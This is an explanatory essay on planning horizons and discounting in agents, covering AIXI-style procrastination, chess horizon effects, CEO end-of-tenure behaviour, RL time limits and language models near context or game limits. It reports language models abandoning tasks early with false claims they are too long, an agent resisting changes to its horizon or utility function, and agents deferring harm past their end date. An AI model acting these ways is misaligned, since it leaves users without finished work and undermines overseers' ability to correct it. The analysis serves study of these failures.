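Lattimore and Hutter remark that game-playing programs often use fixed-depth search and that serious inconsistency in them seems rare. They give no data but presume, plausibly, that most strategic games don't have rewards like those in their example. Their agent procrastinates because the reward is certain to be there at the next step and to be slightly larger, and it will keep growing forever. In chess, the opponent moves next and usually removes the opportunity. Winning a piece also immediately improves the program's rough score for the position, so the program gains something by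 acting now.

Even when the opponent can't prevent checkmate, a program that gives every forced checkmate the same score could keep checkmate within reach on every move and never deliver it. Programmers avoid this by scoring quicker checkmates higher, which works like slightly discounting later rewards.

A chess program's horizon comes from limited computing power rather than its values, so it has no reason to revise its plan once its search reaches the end of the game. Similarly, the people in a model by the economists Gabaix and Laibson reverse their preferences because they forecast the future imperfectly. They don't want to bind themselves to a plan, and they discount the future less when they have more experience or more time to think.

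### A simulated procrastinator

Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017), in *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation*, observed these effects in a running program. Their agent, AIμ, is a variant of AIXI that already knows how its environment works. It doesn't need to learn, so any difference in behaviour comes from the discounting or from planning errors. The agent plans by Monte Carlo tree search, which samples many possible action sequences and concentrates on the promising ones.

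At any step, the agent can take a reward of 4 or choose the other action, which earns 1,000 if taken six times in a row but nothing for the first five. Each run lasted 200 steps. An agent that always went for the large reward earned 33,000, while one that always took the small reward earned 792. For most runs, the search looked 10 steps ahead and drew 10,000 samples. Lamont and colleagues counted an action as inconsistent if it differed from what the agent had planned one step earlier. They didn't compare actions with older plans, because the last steps of a plan are unreliable when the search stops there.

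With geometric discounting, the agent took no inconsistent actions at any γ tested from 0.1 to 1.0. It took the small reward every time when γ was 0.4 or less and earned the full 33,000 when γ was 0.6 or more. At γ = 0.5 it wavered between the two, probably because the search wasn't accurate enough to separate options of similar value.

The run with γ = 1.0 in effect tested a moving horizon, since the agent looked 10 steps ahead and weighted them all equally. It did well, but the rewards suggest that it was partly lucky. Leaving immediately earns 1,000 and allows four more steps for collecting small rewards, for a total of 1,016. Taking one small reward before leaving also earns 1,016. The agent had no preference between the two, and a program that broke the tie the other way could have stayed put forever.

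Lamont and colleagues varied κ from 1.0 to 3.0 in an agent with hyperbolic discounting, and the agent procrastinated at one value, κ = 1.8. At every step, it planned to take the small reward once more and then leave for the large one, but it never left. All 200 of its actions were inconsistent with the plan from the step before, and it earned 792, the same as an agent that never planned to leave.

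Hyperbolic weights can trap an agent in this way. Suppose κ = 10. If the agent leaves now, the 1,000 is five steps away and is worth 1,000/51, or 19.6. If it waits one step to take the small reward first, it gets 4 now and the 1,000 is worth 1,000/61, or 16.4, for a total of 20.4. Waiting two steps is worth only about 18.4, so the best plan is to wait exactly one step and then leave. At the next step, the agent faces the same numbers and waits again. This happens because an extra step of delay removes most of an immediate reward's value but little of a distant one's.

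However, the published value of κ doesn't fit the published formula. At κ = 1.8, the formula values leaving now at 100 and waiting one step at about 89, so the agent should leave at once. Lamont and colleagues also report that the agent became far-sighted when κ rose above 1.8, but in the formula a larger κ makes an agent more short-sighted. Either the program used different weights or its search missed the better plan. The run is therefore poor evidence about which values of κ cause procrastination, though it is good evidence that a working planner can procrastinate for its whole life.

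They also tested a discount whose horizon grows with the agent's age, giving step *t* the weight *t* to the power −1.01. The agent took the small reward for about 100 steps, then began to alternate, and finally chose the large reward every time. It never broke a plan, yet it earned only 15,412, less than half of the maximum. Its early preference for the small reward is again hard to reconcile with the formula, which at step 1 gives the reward of 1,000 a weight of about one sixth. Still, a time-consistent agent can do badly if it keeps to a poor plan.

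### Playing against later selves

The agent described so far never learns from its broken plans. At each step, it assumes that it will follow its current plan. A more sophisticated agent could predict its own changes of mind and treat each later self as another player in a game, with its own preferences.

Lattimore and Hutter give an example with three steps. At step 1, the agent can take a reward of 4 and finish, or take 1 and continue. If it continues, then at step 2 it can either take 3 and finish, or take 1 and get another 3 at step 3. At step 1, the agent weights the three steps 2, 1 and 2. Taking 4 immediately is worth 8 to it, and the longest path is worth 2 + 1 + 6 = 9, so it prefers the longest path. But at step 2 the agent will weight the last two steps 3 and 1, so taking 3 and finishing will be worth 9, and continuing only 6. Continuing from step 1 will therefore lead to rewards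 of 1 and 3, which are worth only 5 at step 1, so an agent that foresees this takes the 4 instead.

This reasoning works backwards from the last decision, but the agent that goes up or right has no last decision. Lattimore and Hutter instead look for a *subgame-perfect equilibrium*, a plan that no self would want to depart from at its own step if all the others follow it. They prove that at least one exists in every environment they consider.

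With *H* = 2 there are exactly two. In one, the agent is ready to go up at every odd step, and in the other at every even step. In the odd version, the agent at step 1 knows that it won't go up at step 2. If it waited, it would go up at step 3, which is outside its horizon and has no value to it now, so it goes up immediately and collects 1/2. In the even version, the agent at step 1 can rely on going up at step 2, so it waits and collects 2/3. Lattimore and Hutter suggest that the agent at step 1 could choose the even version, since it moves first.

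Foresight also makes a longer horizon useful again. With *H* = 10, the agent can follow a plan to go up at step 10 and, if it fails to, at every tenth step after that. At step 10, the next planned chance is ten steps away, just outside the horizon, so the agent goes up and collects a reward of 10/11.

The agent needs to know exactly how it will weight rewards at every future step, which is hard for a system that learns or that people update. Its selves at different steps also need to follow the same equilibrium. If the agent at step 1 waits because it expects the even equilibrium, but the agent at step 2 follows the odd one, it waits again. Lattimore and Hutter found surprisingly little research on how players might choose between equilibria, which they consider another reason to use consistent weights from the beginning.

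### Binding the later self

An agent that foresees a change of mind may be able to prevent it. Suppose the agent with *H* = 2 expects all its later selves to keep waiting, so it takes 1/2 at step 1. A device that forced it to go up at step 2 would bring it 2/3, so it should be willing to give up as much as 1/6 to have the device. An agent that wrongly expects to keep its plan would give up nothing, because it sees no need for the device.

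Commitment can look wasteful when a person pays to make it and then pays again to undo it. Suppose the person with κ = 0.2 is choosing between $100 on day 30 and $110 on day 31. On day 0, they pay 50 cents to lock in the $110. On day 30, they pay another 50 cents to undo the arrangement and take the $100. They end up with $99, when they could have had the full $100 by never committing.

But the person pays twice only if their preferences are inconsistent and they also fail, on day 0, to predict what they will do on day 30. If a later payment can undo the lock, the first payment has no lasting effect, and a person who foresees this keeps the 50 cents. If nothing can undo the lock, the person pays once and ends up with $109.50.

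Selves that want different things could also bargain, as people do. But the earlier self has to act first and can't undo its part if the later self breaks the deal, so the bargain needs an outside enforcer or some other reason for the later self to honour it. An AI that serves several people can face a similar problem even if each person is consistent, because averaging their discount factors can produce inconsistent weights.

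### Freezing the horizon

An AI that can rewrite its own program could settle all its future choices at once. In *a hypothesis concerning discounting*, abramdemski argues that a hyperbolic discounter able to modify itself perfectly would fix its hyperbola to a specific point in time. The agent judges its possible later selves by its present weights, so it most prefers one that keeps using those same weights. It therefore replaces "steps from now" in its program with "steps from today's date", which makes it time consistent from then on.

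The same change turns a moving horizon into a fixed end date. If the agent with *H* = 2 freezes its weights at step 1, it counts only steps 1 and 2 from then on, so it goes up at step 2 and collects 2/3. An AI with a ten-year moving horizon that rewrites itself at the start of 2030 will give no weight to anything after 2039. A designer who chose a moving horizon to avoid an end date will therefore still get one, and when it falls depends on when the agent first became able to rewrite itself.

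A frozen hyperbola has the side effect of making the agent more and more patient. With κ = 0.2 per day, one more day of delay reduces the weight of an immediate reward by 17% on the day of the change, but by only 0.1% a thousand days later. In a growing economy like Freeman's, the agent could therefore eventually start putting off all its spending.

All this assumes that the agent predicts its own inconsistency and can rewrite itself without error. abramdemski sees a weaker version in people, whose hyperbolic discounting appears to fade as they mature. The hypothesis is that people find inconsistency painful and so hold themselves to earlier plans, which may also explain why they stick with projects that have stopped making sense.

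Designers who want the horizon to keep moving need to remove the agent's reason to freeze it. *Continually-adjusted discounted preferences* proposes that people keep changing the agent's utility function as time passes and compensate the agent, in utility, for what it loses with each change. One purpose is to keep the discount from making events in the distant past extremely valuable. If weights shrink by 5% a year from a fixed date, they also grow by about 5% for each year before it, and an agent that thought time travel even slightly possible might search for a way to affect the big bang. At each adjustment, people would replace the value of past events with a much smaller one.

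In Lattimore and Hutter's example, the compensation would have to be large. At step 1 the agent expects 2/3 from going up at step 2. If people then move its horizon forward, it won't go up, so the compensation has to be the full 2/3, and 3/4 at the next step. This removes the agent's reason to resist the changes, but the compensation is only a number in its utility function, and the agent still never goes up.

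## What an end date does to the choices made near it

An agent with a fixed end date sticks to its plans, but those plans can do damage as the date gets closer. An *end-of-horizon distortion* is a choice an agent makes only because the later consequences fall outside its horizon. The agent may stop investing, use up its resources, leave problems until after the end date or stop cooperating.

Suppose a gardener runs an orchard until an end date at year 20 and counts every reward up to then equally. A tree costs 10 to plant and yields fruit worth 3 a year from the fifth year after planting.

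### Planting and upkeep stop

A tree planted in year 1 bears fruit from year 6 to year 20. Its 15 crops are worth 45, for a profit of 35. A tree planted in year 12 bears four crops before the end date and still makes a profit of 2. A tree planted in year 13 would bear only three crops that count, worth 9, so the gardener stops planting after year 12.

Upkeep continues for longer than planting because its benefits come sooner. Suppose it costs 5 to mend the fence, which keeps out deer that would eat 2 worth of fruit in every later year. Mending it in year 17 saves 6, so the gardener does it. Mending it in year 18 would save only 4, so the gardener leaves the fence broken. The slowest projects stop first, so the end date affects planting long before it visibly affects the fruit.

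### Stocks run down

Once the gardener has picked the crop in year 20, the trees have no further value to them, so felling the trees for firewood at any price beats keeping them. If a timber merchant visits only once, the gardener would sell a mature tree for anything above 30 after the harvest in year 10, and for anything above 3 after the harvest in year 19. A gardener with γ = 0.95 and no end date would refuse anything below 57 in any year, as long as the trees keep bearing fruit.

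The felling can also start early. If the gardener can't fell every tree in one year and firewood brings 5 a tree, it pays to start after the harvest in year 19, because the gardener then loses only one crop, worth 3, for each tree felled. An agent nearing an end date can use up savings, soil and machinery in the same way.

Using up a resource before the end date is a mistake only when it would have been worth something to someone afterwards. If a developer is going to bulldoze the orchard in year 21, the gardener is right to sell the wood. Likewise, the operators of a space probe that is about to burn up have no reason to save its fuel.

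Moving the end date to year 40 delays all of this by twenty years.

| | End date at year 20 | End date at year 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Profit from the fruit of a tree planted in year 1 | 35 | 95 |
| Last year in which planting pays | 12 | 32 |
| Last year in which mending the fence pays | 17 | 37 |
| Year in which any price for firewood is enough | 20 | 40 |

The gardener still stops planting eight years before the end, but those eight years are now a fifth of the period instead of two fifths. A tree that took 45 years to bear fruit wouldn't be worth planting with either end date.

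If a designer waits until year 19 to extend the end date, nobody will have planted a tree for seven years. The gardener also has a reason to resist the extension. With the new date, the gardener's later self would leave the trees standing in year 20, and by the gardener's present weights that would only lose the firewood money.

### Costs move past the date

The gardener can also do well by arranging for costs to fall in year 21. For example, the gardener would use a cheap weedkiller that saves 2 in year 20 but ruins the soil, at a cost of 30 to whoever has the orchard next. If a bill for 5 were due in year 20, the gardener would pay a fee of 1 to put it off for a year, even if the bill then doubled.

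Cutting down the trees can destroy only what the orchard already contains, but later harm can be arbitrarily large. In principle, a gardener who ignores everything after year 20 would accept the destruction of the galaxy in year 21 in return for one more apple in year 20.

This distortion can also occur long before the end date. In year 1, a loan of 10 with 100 to repay in year 21 looks like free money to the gardener, because the repayment falls after the end date. If the end date were year 40, the gardener would turn that loan down but accept one due in year 41. A later end date helps mainly because fewer costs can be put off for that long.

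### Chess programs that delay a loss

Early chess programs also made sacrifices to delay losses, but for a different reason. Berliner (1973), in *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program*, called this the *horizon effect*. A chess program usually searches to a fixed depth, measured in *plies* (single moves by one player), and scores the positions it reaches. Most programs play out any captures before scoring, which is called a quiescence search, to avoid stopping halfway through an exchange of pieces.

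*Chess as Problem Solving* (Berliner, 1974) gives an example with a three-ply search. Black's pawns are about to trap a white bishop, and White can't save it. If the bishop retreats, a black pawn moves up to trap it, and the quiescence search finds that the bishop is lost. The program then tries pushing a white pawn to attack a knight. Black takes the pawn and the bishop retreats, which uses up the three plies. Black's next move would trap the bishop, but the quiescence search leaves it out because it isn't a capture. The program therefore scores the position as if White has lost a pawn and kept the bishop.

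White therefore gives up the pawn. At the next turn the bishop still can't be saved, and the program trades a rook for a bishop to delay the loss again. Berliner had seen programs do this for five or six moves in a row and go from well ahead to hopelessly behind.

He also describes a *positive horizon effect*, in which a program takes a gain too early because the gain has to fall within its search. In one position, White has a pawn close to becoming a queen. Pushing it at once forces Black to give up a knight for it. If White made two quiet bishop moves first, the pawn would become a queen, but that takes longer than the three plies the program searches. As with the gardener's felling, the program trades away something that would be worth more later.

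Searching slightly further ahead does little to help. Some programs of the time searched their preferred line two plies deeper, which exposed threats that took one move to carry out but not those that took two. Berliner concluded that "merely shifting the horizon" was no cure. Better search has since removed most of the problem in practice. *Darkness on the Horizon (1)* (Friedel, 2020) shows a position in which many early programs gave up four pawns, and a won game, trying to save a rook. Friedel wanted readers to play against a program that made this mistake, but the engine on his website still won with a thousandth of a second per move.

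The chess program gives up the pawn because its search doesn't reach the loss of the bishop. The gardener who puts off the bill has predicted it correctly but gives it no weight. More computing power would therefore stop the program's useless sacrifices, but would probably help the gardener find more bills to put off until year 21.

Others can exploit either limit. In 1983, Friedel was losing to a commercial chess computer but got a draw by declining to capture a knight that the computer couldn't save. The computer gave up two pawns to protect the knight. A lender who knew the gardener's end date could exploit it in a similar way by offering loans due in year 21.

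### Cooperation breaks down

In *Ethics for Machines*, Hall connects the horizon effect with honesty. He argues that an agent that plans further ahead has more reason to be honest, because cheating among other intelligent agents is likely to be discovered and to hurt the cheat later. With a fixed end date, this reason gets weaker every year. Freeman admitted that his design had no way to specify promises. The AI's only incentive to keep one would be the consequences of keeping it, and he thought it might behave better if its horizon was long enough for those consequences to matter.

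Suppose the gardener and a neighbour can help with each other's harvest every year. Each loses 1 by helping and gains 3 by being helped, so if both help, each gains 2. Whatever the neighbour does, the gardener ends this year 1 better off by not helping. Economists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*. The only selfish reason to help this year is to get help in later years.

Now suppose the gardener and the neighbour both know that year 20 is the last year that counts. Neither can gain from the other's goodwill after that, so neither helps in year 20. Helping in year 19 can't earn any help in year 20, so neither helps in year 19. The same reasoning, called *backward induction*, applies to every earlier year, back to year 1. Moving the end date to year 40 adds twenty steps to the argument but doesn't change its conclusion. The gardener plants trees normally until year 12, but on this reasoning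 never helps the neighbour.

The argument holds only if both of them know which year is the last. If the neighbour doesn't know the end date and helps until the gardener first refuses, the gardener does best to help for 19 years and refuse in the twentieth.

It also fails if there is no fixed last year. Suppose the arrangement has the same chance of continuing each year, and the neighbour never helps again after a refusal. Refusing gains the gardener 1 now but loses 2 in every later year that the arrangement lasts. If the chance of continuing is at least one in three, refusing is no better than helping. The same is true if the arrangement never ends and the gardener's discount factor is at least 1/3.

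Doubt about the other player can also keep cooperation going. *Rational cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) shows that rational players may cooperate for a time if they aren't sure of each other's options, motives or behaviour. If the gardener suspects that the neighbour is simply the kind of person who returns favours, helping is worthwhile for most of the twenty years because it keeps the favours coming. Even a selfish neighbour then has a reason to act like someone who returns favours.

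### What people do when they know the last round

Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested backward induction on 212 students at New York University. Each student played 20 or 30 repeated prisoner's dilemma games, each with a new partner. The games lasted either four or eight rounds, and the players knew the number in advance. In each round, players got 51 points each if both cooperated and 39 each if both defected. In the easy version, a player who defected against a cooperator got 63 and the cooperator got 22. In the difficult version, these payoffs were 87 and 5.

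Backward induction predicts no cooperation in any round. The table shows how often the students cooperated and how confident a player needed to be in their partner for cooperation to be worth trying.

| Version | Confidence needed | First round, games 1–15 | First round, games 16–30 | Last round, games 1–15 | Last round, games 16–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult, 4 rounds | 100% | 29.1% | 19.5% | 4.1% | 3.2% |
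| Difficult, 8 rounds | 41% | 49.3% | 57.1% | 7.9% | 4.0% |
| Easy, 4 rounds | 41% | 49.0% | 45.2% | 10.4% | 3.8% |
| Easy, 8 rounds | 19% | 79.7% | 88.2% | 9.0% | 3.0% |

The confidence figure comes from comparing two simple strategies, which are to cooperate until the partner defects and to defect always. The same calculation works for the gardener. If the neighbour helps until refused, helping for twenty years brings 40 and always refusing brings 3. If the neighbour always refuses, the gardener loses 1 by helping once. With *p* as the chance that the neighbour helps until refused, the two strategies are equally good when

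40*p* − (1 − *p*) = 3*p*,

which gives *p* = 1/38, or less than 3%. With an end date at year 40, it falls to 1/78. So a later date makes no difference to backward induction, but it makes helping a better bet for anyone who doubts that the neighbour reasons that way.

Embrey and colleagues chose the payoffs so that the difficult eight-round game and the easy four-round game required the same confidence that the other player would cooperate. First-round cooperation rates in the two games were statistically indistinguishable. If people cooperate in long games because they struggle to reason back through many rounds, they should have cooperated more in the eight-round game. A longer game seems to encourage cooperation mainly by making it more valuable.

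The students learned to expect the end. More and more of them cooperated up to some round of their own choosing and then defected. In the easy eight-round game, the share of play that fitted this pattern exactly rose from 57% in the first game to 89% in the last. The best response to a partner who will defect from round 5 is to defect from round 4, so cooperation gradually breaks down earlier. Among pairs who got past the first round, the most common point of breakdown moved about one round earlier every ten games.

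These two kinds of learning help explain why earlier experiments seemed to contradict each other. As players settle into the pattern, they cooperate more in the early rounds, which can hide that they also defect sooner at the end. Embrey and colleagues also found the shift towards this pattern in the earlier data they reanalysed.

To estimate the effect of more practice, the researchers fitted a learning model to each student and simulated up to 1,000 games. In the easy eight-round version, first-round cooperation stayed above 80% even after long experience, but round 5 cooperation fell to about 9% by the thousandth game. In the other versions, cooperation soon fell below 10%. These results extrapolate from at most 30 real games, so they are much weaker evidence than the table.

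### Executives near retirement

A chief executive who is about to retire faces a choice like the gardener's in year 13. Spending on research lowers this year's profit and any bonus that depends on it, and the new products may not arrive until after the executive has left. Dechow and Sloan (1991) found in *Executive incentives and the horizon problem* that CEOs spent less on research and development in their final years in office.

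Other researchers have disputed this. Gibbons and Murphy (1992), in *Does Executive Compensation Affect Investment?*, expected to find the same cuts but found that spending on research and advertising tended to be highest in a CEO's last years. Cazier (2011), in *Measuring R&D curtailment among short-horizon CEOs*, attributed much of the disagreement to differences in method. Most of the evidence for cuts came from comparing CEOs of different ages or lengths of service, whose companies also differ in other ways. When he followed the same CEOs over time, in a broad sample of large US companies, he found no cuts. A struggling company may also cut research and replace its CEO in the same year, even if the CEO did not plan around the departure date.

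Fixed-term contracts give a clearer end date than retirement. strategy+business' *How CEO Security Affects Investment Strategies* describes a 2011 working paper in which Moqi Xu examined 3,717 CEO contracts and employment terms. Investment fell by 8% in the second-to-last year of a contract and by another 9% in the last, or about 16% in total. But CEOs without a fixed term also reduced investment over time, so some of the decline may only reflect new CEOs starting new projects. They also invested less than fixed-term CEOs throughout, as one would expect of people who could lose their jobs in any year.

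Some better evidence comes from unscheduled events. *Reductions in CEO Career Horizons and Corporate Policies* (Aktas, Boone and colleagues, 2019) studied CEOs who became seriously ill or had a close relative fall ill or die. These CEOs tended to leave sooner, and before they left, their companies spent less on research and equipment and paid out more cash. A failing business is less likely to explain these changes, because nobody could predict the events from the companies' circumstances. But an ill or grieving CEO might have less energy for new projects.

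The end date that affects a CEO's investment choices may be the date the CEO gets paid. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Managerial Short-Termism and Investment* describes a study of stock options that became available to CEOs earlier than planned. In the study, CEOs with more short-term incentives spent less on long-term investment.

CEOs can also leave problems for after they go. The University of Arkansas' *CEOs Issue More Optimistic Earnings Forecasts in Terminal Year of Employment* reports that retiring CEOs publish more earnings forecasts in their final year, and that these tend to be too optimistic. Any disappointment is likely to come after they have left. The bias was greater when CEOs had more pay tied to the company's shares, and smaller when companies monitored them more closely.

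*R&D investment, Disclosure and the Horizon Problem* cites a 2004 study by Cheng, who found that as a CEO nears retirement, boards' pay committees adjust the CEO's contract to discourage cuts in research. If this works, research spending could hold steady even though the CEO is tempted to cut it.

Age also complicates the comparison. Brenner's *Why do older CEOs invest less?* describes an experiment with more than 3,700 Danish CEOs, in which older CEOs rated identical investment opportunities as less attractive than younger CEOs did. Neither shorter horizons nor greater caution about risk readily explained the difference.

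Many CEOs also care about what happens after they leave, so retirement is not a planning horizon for them in the strict sense. *CEO career horizon and innovation* (Joo, Georgakakis and Sidhu, 2025) proposes that investment in radical innovation falls as a CEO's remaining time gets shorter, then rises near the end, when the CEO's legacy starts to matter more than short-term profit. The gardener has no such reason to spare the trees in year 20 unless the designer adds a terminal value, a reward for the state of the orchard at the end.

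## How current AI systems behave near a limit and when waiting pays

Many AI systems learn under a time limit without information about how much time is left, which can distort what they learn.

### Training with a hidden clock

In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues distinguished two kinds of time limit on training episodes. Some are part of the task, as in a game that lasts three minutes. Others apply to tasks with no natural end, such as learning to walk, which developers restart only so that the agent practises in more varied situations.

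Many learning programs estimate how much discounted reward will follow from each situation. After every step, the program moves its estimate for the old situation towards the reward it just received plus the discount factor γ times its estimate for the new situation. Programmers call this *bootstrapping*, because one estimate helps correct another. If the episode has ended, the program uses the last reward alone, because no more reward can follow.

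Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 for every step it stays upright, with γ = 0.99. Staying upright indefinitely is worth 1/(1 − 0.99), or 100. If developers cut episodes off after 50 steps and the program treats each cut-off as a real ending, one update in fifty values being upright at only 1. The program can't distinguish the last step from any other, so it averages the conflicting updates and settles on a value of about 34, about the same value it would reach with γ = 0.97 and no cut-offs. Its effective horizon shrinks from 69 steps to about 23, even though the discount factor is still 0.99.

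The remedy depends on what the limit is for. If the limit is part of the task, Pardo and colleagues give the agent the remaining time as an input, so it can learn a separate value for each moment. If the limit exists only for training, they keep bootstrapping at the cut-off as though the episode had continued, and the robot's estimate settles at 100.

One of their test problems rewards waiting. The agent can stay where it is and earn nothing, or jump once for a reward of 1 and then lose 1 at every remaining step. In a ten-step episode, jumping at the first step gives a total of −8, while jumping at the last gives 1. An agent that can see how many steps remain can learn to wait and jump at the last one, but an agent without that information can do no better than never jumping.

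An agent that can see the clock also learns to take more risks near the end. In another problem, a driver behind a queue of cars can stay in line, with a 50% chance of moving up one place, or overtake, with an 80% chance of moving up and a 10% chance of a crash that ends the episode. Only reaching the exit earns a reward. One place from the exit with one step left, overtaking is better. With two steps left, staying in line first and overtaking only if that fails gives the driver a 90% chance of reaching the exit, compared with 88% for overtaking straight away. The agent with a clock learned to adapt to the time left, while agents without one settled on a fixed mixture of safe and dangerous moves.

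The clearest example of a time limit distorting an agent's behavior came from a simulated one-legged robot trained to hop as far as possible in 300 steps. When its input included the time remaining, it learned to throw itself forward just before the end, which would have made it fall if the simulation had continued. When Pardo and colleagues instead counted the estimated reward beyond the cut-off (bootstrapping), training on episodes of a few hundred steps produced a robot that could hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours.

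These agents practised the same short task many times, so they could learn what happens at the end, whereas a language model working on a new software project has not practised that project. Pardo and colleagues also note that agents without a clock often do reasonably well, for instance when episodes rarely reach the limit or when the agent can infer the time from how far it has travelled.

### Language models that wrap up early

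A language model's *context window* is the text it can refer to while it writes, including what it has written so far. Developers measure it in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. A long task can fill the window, and the model then has to stop unless the software around it clears some space.

*Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025), from Cognition, the company that makes the AI software-writing agent Devin, describes how Anthropic's model took shortcuts or left tasks unfinished when it seemed to predict that its context window would soon run out, even with plenty of room left. Cognition called this "context anxiety". The model consistently underestimated its remaining tokens, and its wrong estimates were very precise. Instructions at the start of the prompt did not stop the behaviour, so the engineers repeated them at the end. They also found that switching on a window of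 1 million tokens but letting the model use only 200,000 worked well.

Anthropic saw the same problem and, according to one of its engineering posts, first tried compaction, in which software replaces the earlier conversation with a summary and the same agent carries on. This wasn't enough with Sonnet 4.5, so the developers had to clear the context window completely and give a fresh agent written notes on what to do next. *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that when Anthropic ran the same software with Claude Opus 4.5, the behaviour was gone and the resets were "dead weight".

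None of these accounts gives a rate, so they can't show how often a model stopped early or how much work it left undone. The two Claude models may also have had different information about their limits. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, the company's servers send some models the size of their context window, then update the count of remaining tokens after every tool call. The document lists Sonnet 4.5 among these models but not Opus 4.5. The rushing may have stopped in Opus 4.5 because Anthropic trained it differently, or because it didn't see a countdown.

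Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context*, measured the behaviour in a controlled setting by giving six models 270 versions of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs. The longest solutions took 4,095 moves, but Igbinedion and colleagues judged that every puzzle fitted within the models' token limits. Other language models then read the reasoning and looked for claims that the task was too long to complete. The table shows how many of each model's failures came from giving up for this reason.

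| Model | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.3% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 41.6% |
| o4 Mini | 19.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.1% |

Sonnet 4.5, the model that caused problems for Cognition, has one of the lowest shares of failures in which the model gave up early. Sonnet 3.7 has the highest, although it isn't on Anthropic's list of models that track their context window. A model can therefore give up early without a countdown. These shares count only failures, so they don't show how often each model gave up overall.

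Igbinedion and colleagues found that accuracy was about 15 percentage points lower when a model expressed this worry, after controlling for the model and the number of disks. When such a model did solve the puzzle, its answer was 54% longer. They think the cause is that models overestimate how many tokens they need. Models that expressed the worry overestimated their token use by 24% on average, and the others underestimated it by 19%. But the researchers asked for these estimates after each attempt, so the estimates don't reveal what the model expected when it decided to stop. A model that gave up might also have estimated the length of a full solution, and even an accurate estimate of that would look too high next to the few tokens it had used.

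### A plan or a habit?

Cognition saw Sonnet 4.5 wrap up early as its context window filled, but also write more notes for its own future use. Wrapping up early would fit an end-of-horizon distortion, in which the model gives no weight to anything after the window fills, but such a model would have no reason to write the notes. Sonnet 4.5 behaves more like an agent preparing to resume its work after an interruption.

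A simpler explanation is that the model may have learned in training to finish early whenever a conversation got long, without working out the consequences each time. This could have happened if answers that ran over a limit received no reward. Cognition suspected that training had taught Sonnet 4.5 to track its token use. A habit of finishing early would explain why the model stopped with room to spare. It would also explain why compaction didn't fix this, since a good planner should stop rushing once compaction frees up space.

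Cognition's trick with the larger window fits both explanations. The engineers kept the real limit at 200,000 tokens and changed only the limit that the model was responding to. A model that plans ahead would slow down if it thought it had more tokens left, and so would a model that had learned to hurry when the count ran low.

Igbinedion and colleagues found that further training can make a model express fewer concerns about length. They trained OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B on correct solutions that contained no such concerns, using only puzzles with an even number of disks, and then tested it on odd numbers. The share of attempts expressing concern fell from 28% to 12% with five disks and from 63% to 34% with seven. Accuracy with five disks rose from 76.7% to 83.3%, a gain of only two puzzles out of 30. It fell to 46.7% for a copy trained on all correct solutions, including those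 that expressed concern. This suggests that the model learns to express these concerns from examples, though training could also have improved the estimates of a model that plans ahead.

A better test would be to tell a model truthfully that a fresh copy will continue from its notes. A model that plans for the finished project should then leave the work half done and describe it carefully, while one acting on habit would still rush to finish. Anthropic comes close to this when it advises developers to tell Claude that the software will compact the context window automatically, so it should not stop early to save tokens. Cognition had to repeat its instructions at both ends of the prompt, which suggests habit, since a planner should need to be told only once. On the present evidence, habit better explains most of what engineers have seen.

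### Games with a known last round

Repeated games have a clearer limit than a context window, because the researcher can tell the model which round is the last. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models on 38 games. Most games, including the prisoner's dilemmas, lasted ten rounds, and the prompt included this number. In the standard prisoner's dilemma, each player got 3 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 5 and the cooperator got 0.

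The table shows how often three models cooperated in the prisoner's dilemmas and similar games.

| Model | First round | Last round | After the opponent cooperated | After the opponent defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99–100% | 56.9% | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9% | 0.0% | 77.5% | 2.8% |
| GPT-5 Nano | under 2.7% | under 2.7% | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Gemini 3 Pro still cooperated more than 54% of the time in round 9, then stopped completely in round 10, the last round. Retaliation can't explain such a sudden drop, so the model was responding to the last round. Against an opponent that begins by cooperating and then copies the other player's previous move, defecting only in the last round earns the most, 32 points, compared with 30 for cooperating throughout. GPT-5 Nano almost never cooperates, as backward induction predicts, but defecting in every round would earn it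 only 14 points against the same opponent.

Affonso suggests that Opus 4.6 may value cooperation for its own sake, since it often cooperates when the other player can no longer punish it. He also allows that it may not apply backward induction to these games. Its drop in cooperation from nearly 100% to 57% is harder to interpret than Gemini's because the whole decline could be retaliation. The most advanced models played only against scripted opponents, some of which always defected, and they met each one once per game. If Opus 4.6 ignored the end of the game and kept responding at the rates in the table, it would still reach 57% in round 10 as long as about 59% of its opponents had cooperated in round 9.

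A model can also cooperate in the last round by mistake. *GPT in Game Theory Experiments* (2023) examined the reasons earlier GPT models gave for doing so. Sometimes the reason was that the other player might retaliate, even though no rounds remained.

Cooperation may not decline when models don't know which round is the last. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), models played 15 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs, but they never learned how many rounds there would be and could send each other messages. Cooperation stayed between 89% and 95% through the final round. The first version of the paper scored this against backward induction, but a correction withdrew the comparison because the players didn't know when the game would end. The models and rules differed from Affonso's, so comparing the two studies doesn't measure the effect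 of knowing the last round.

Even Gemini's sudden defection is limited evidence of planning. Economics textbooks explain that a selfish player should defect in the last round of a prisoner's dilemma, and a model trained on them can apply the rule without looking ahead. An unfamiliar task, such as the orchard, would be a better test because the model would have to work out for itself when planting is no longer worthwhile.

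### Running a business for a year

Simulated businesses come closer to that kind of test. *Vending-Bench* (2025) puts a language model in charge of a vending machine. Each task is simple, but performance often gets worse over a long run. A later version, Vending-Bench 2, lasts for a simulated year. An agent that knew when the year ended would have a reason to stop ordering stock it couldn't sell in time.

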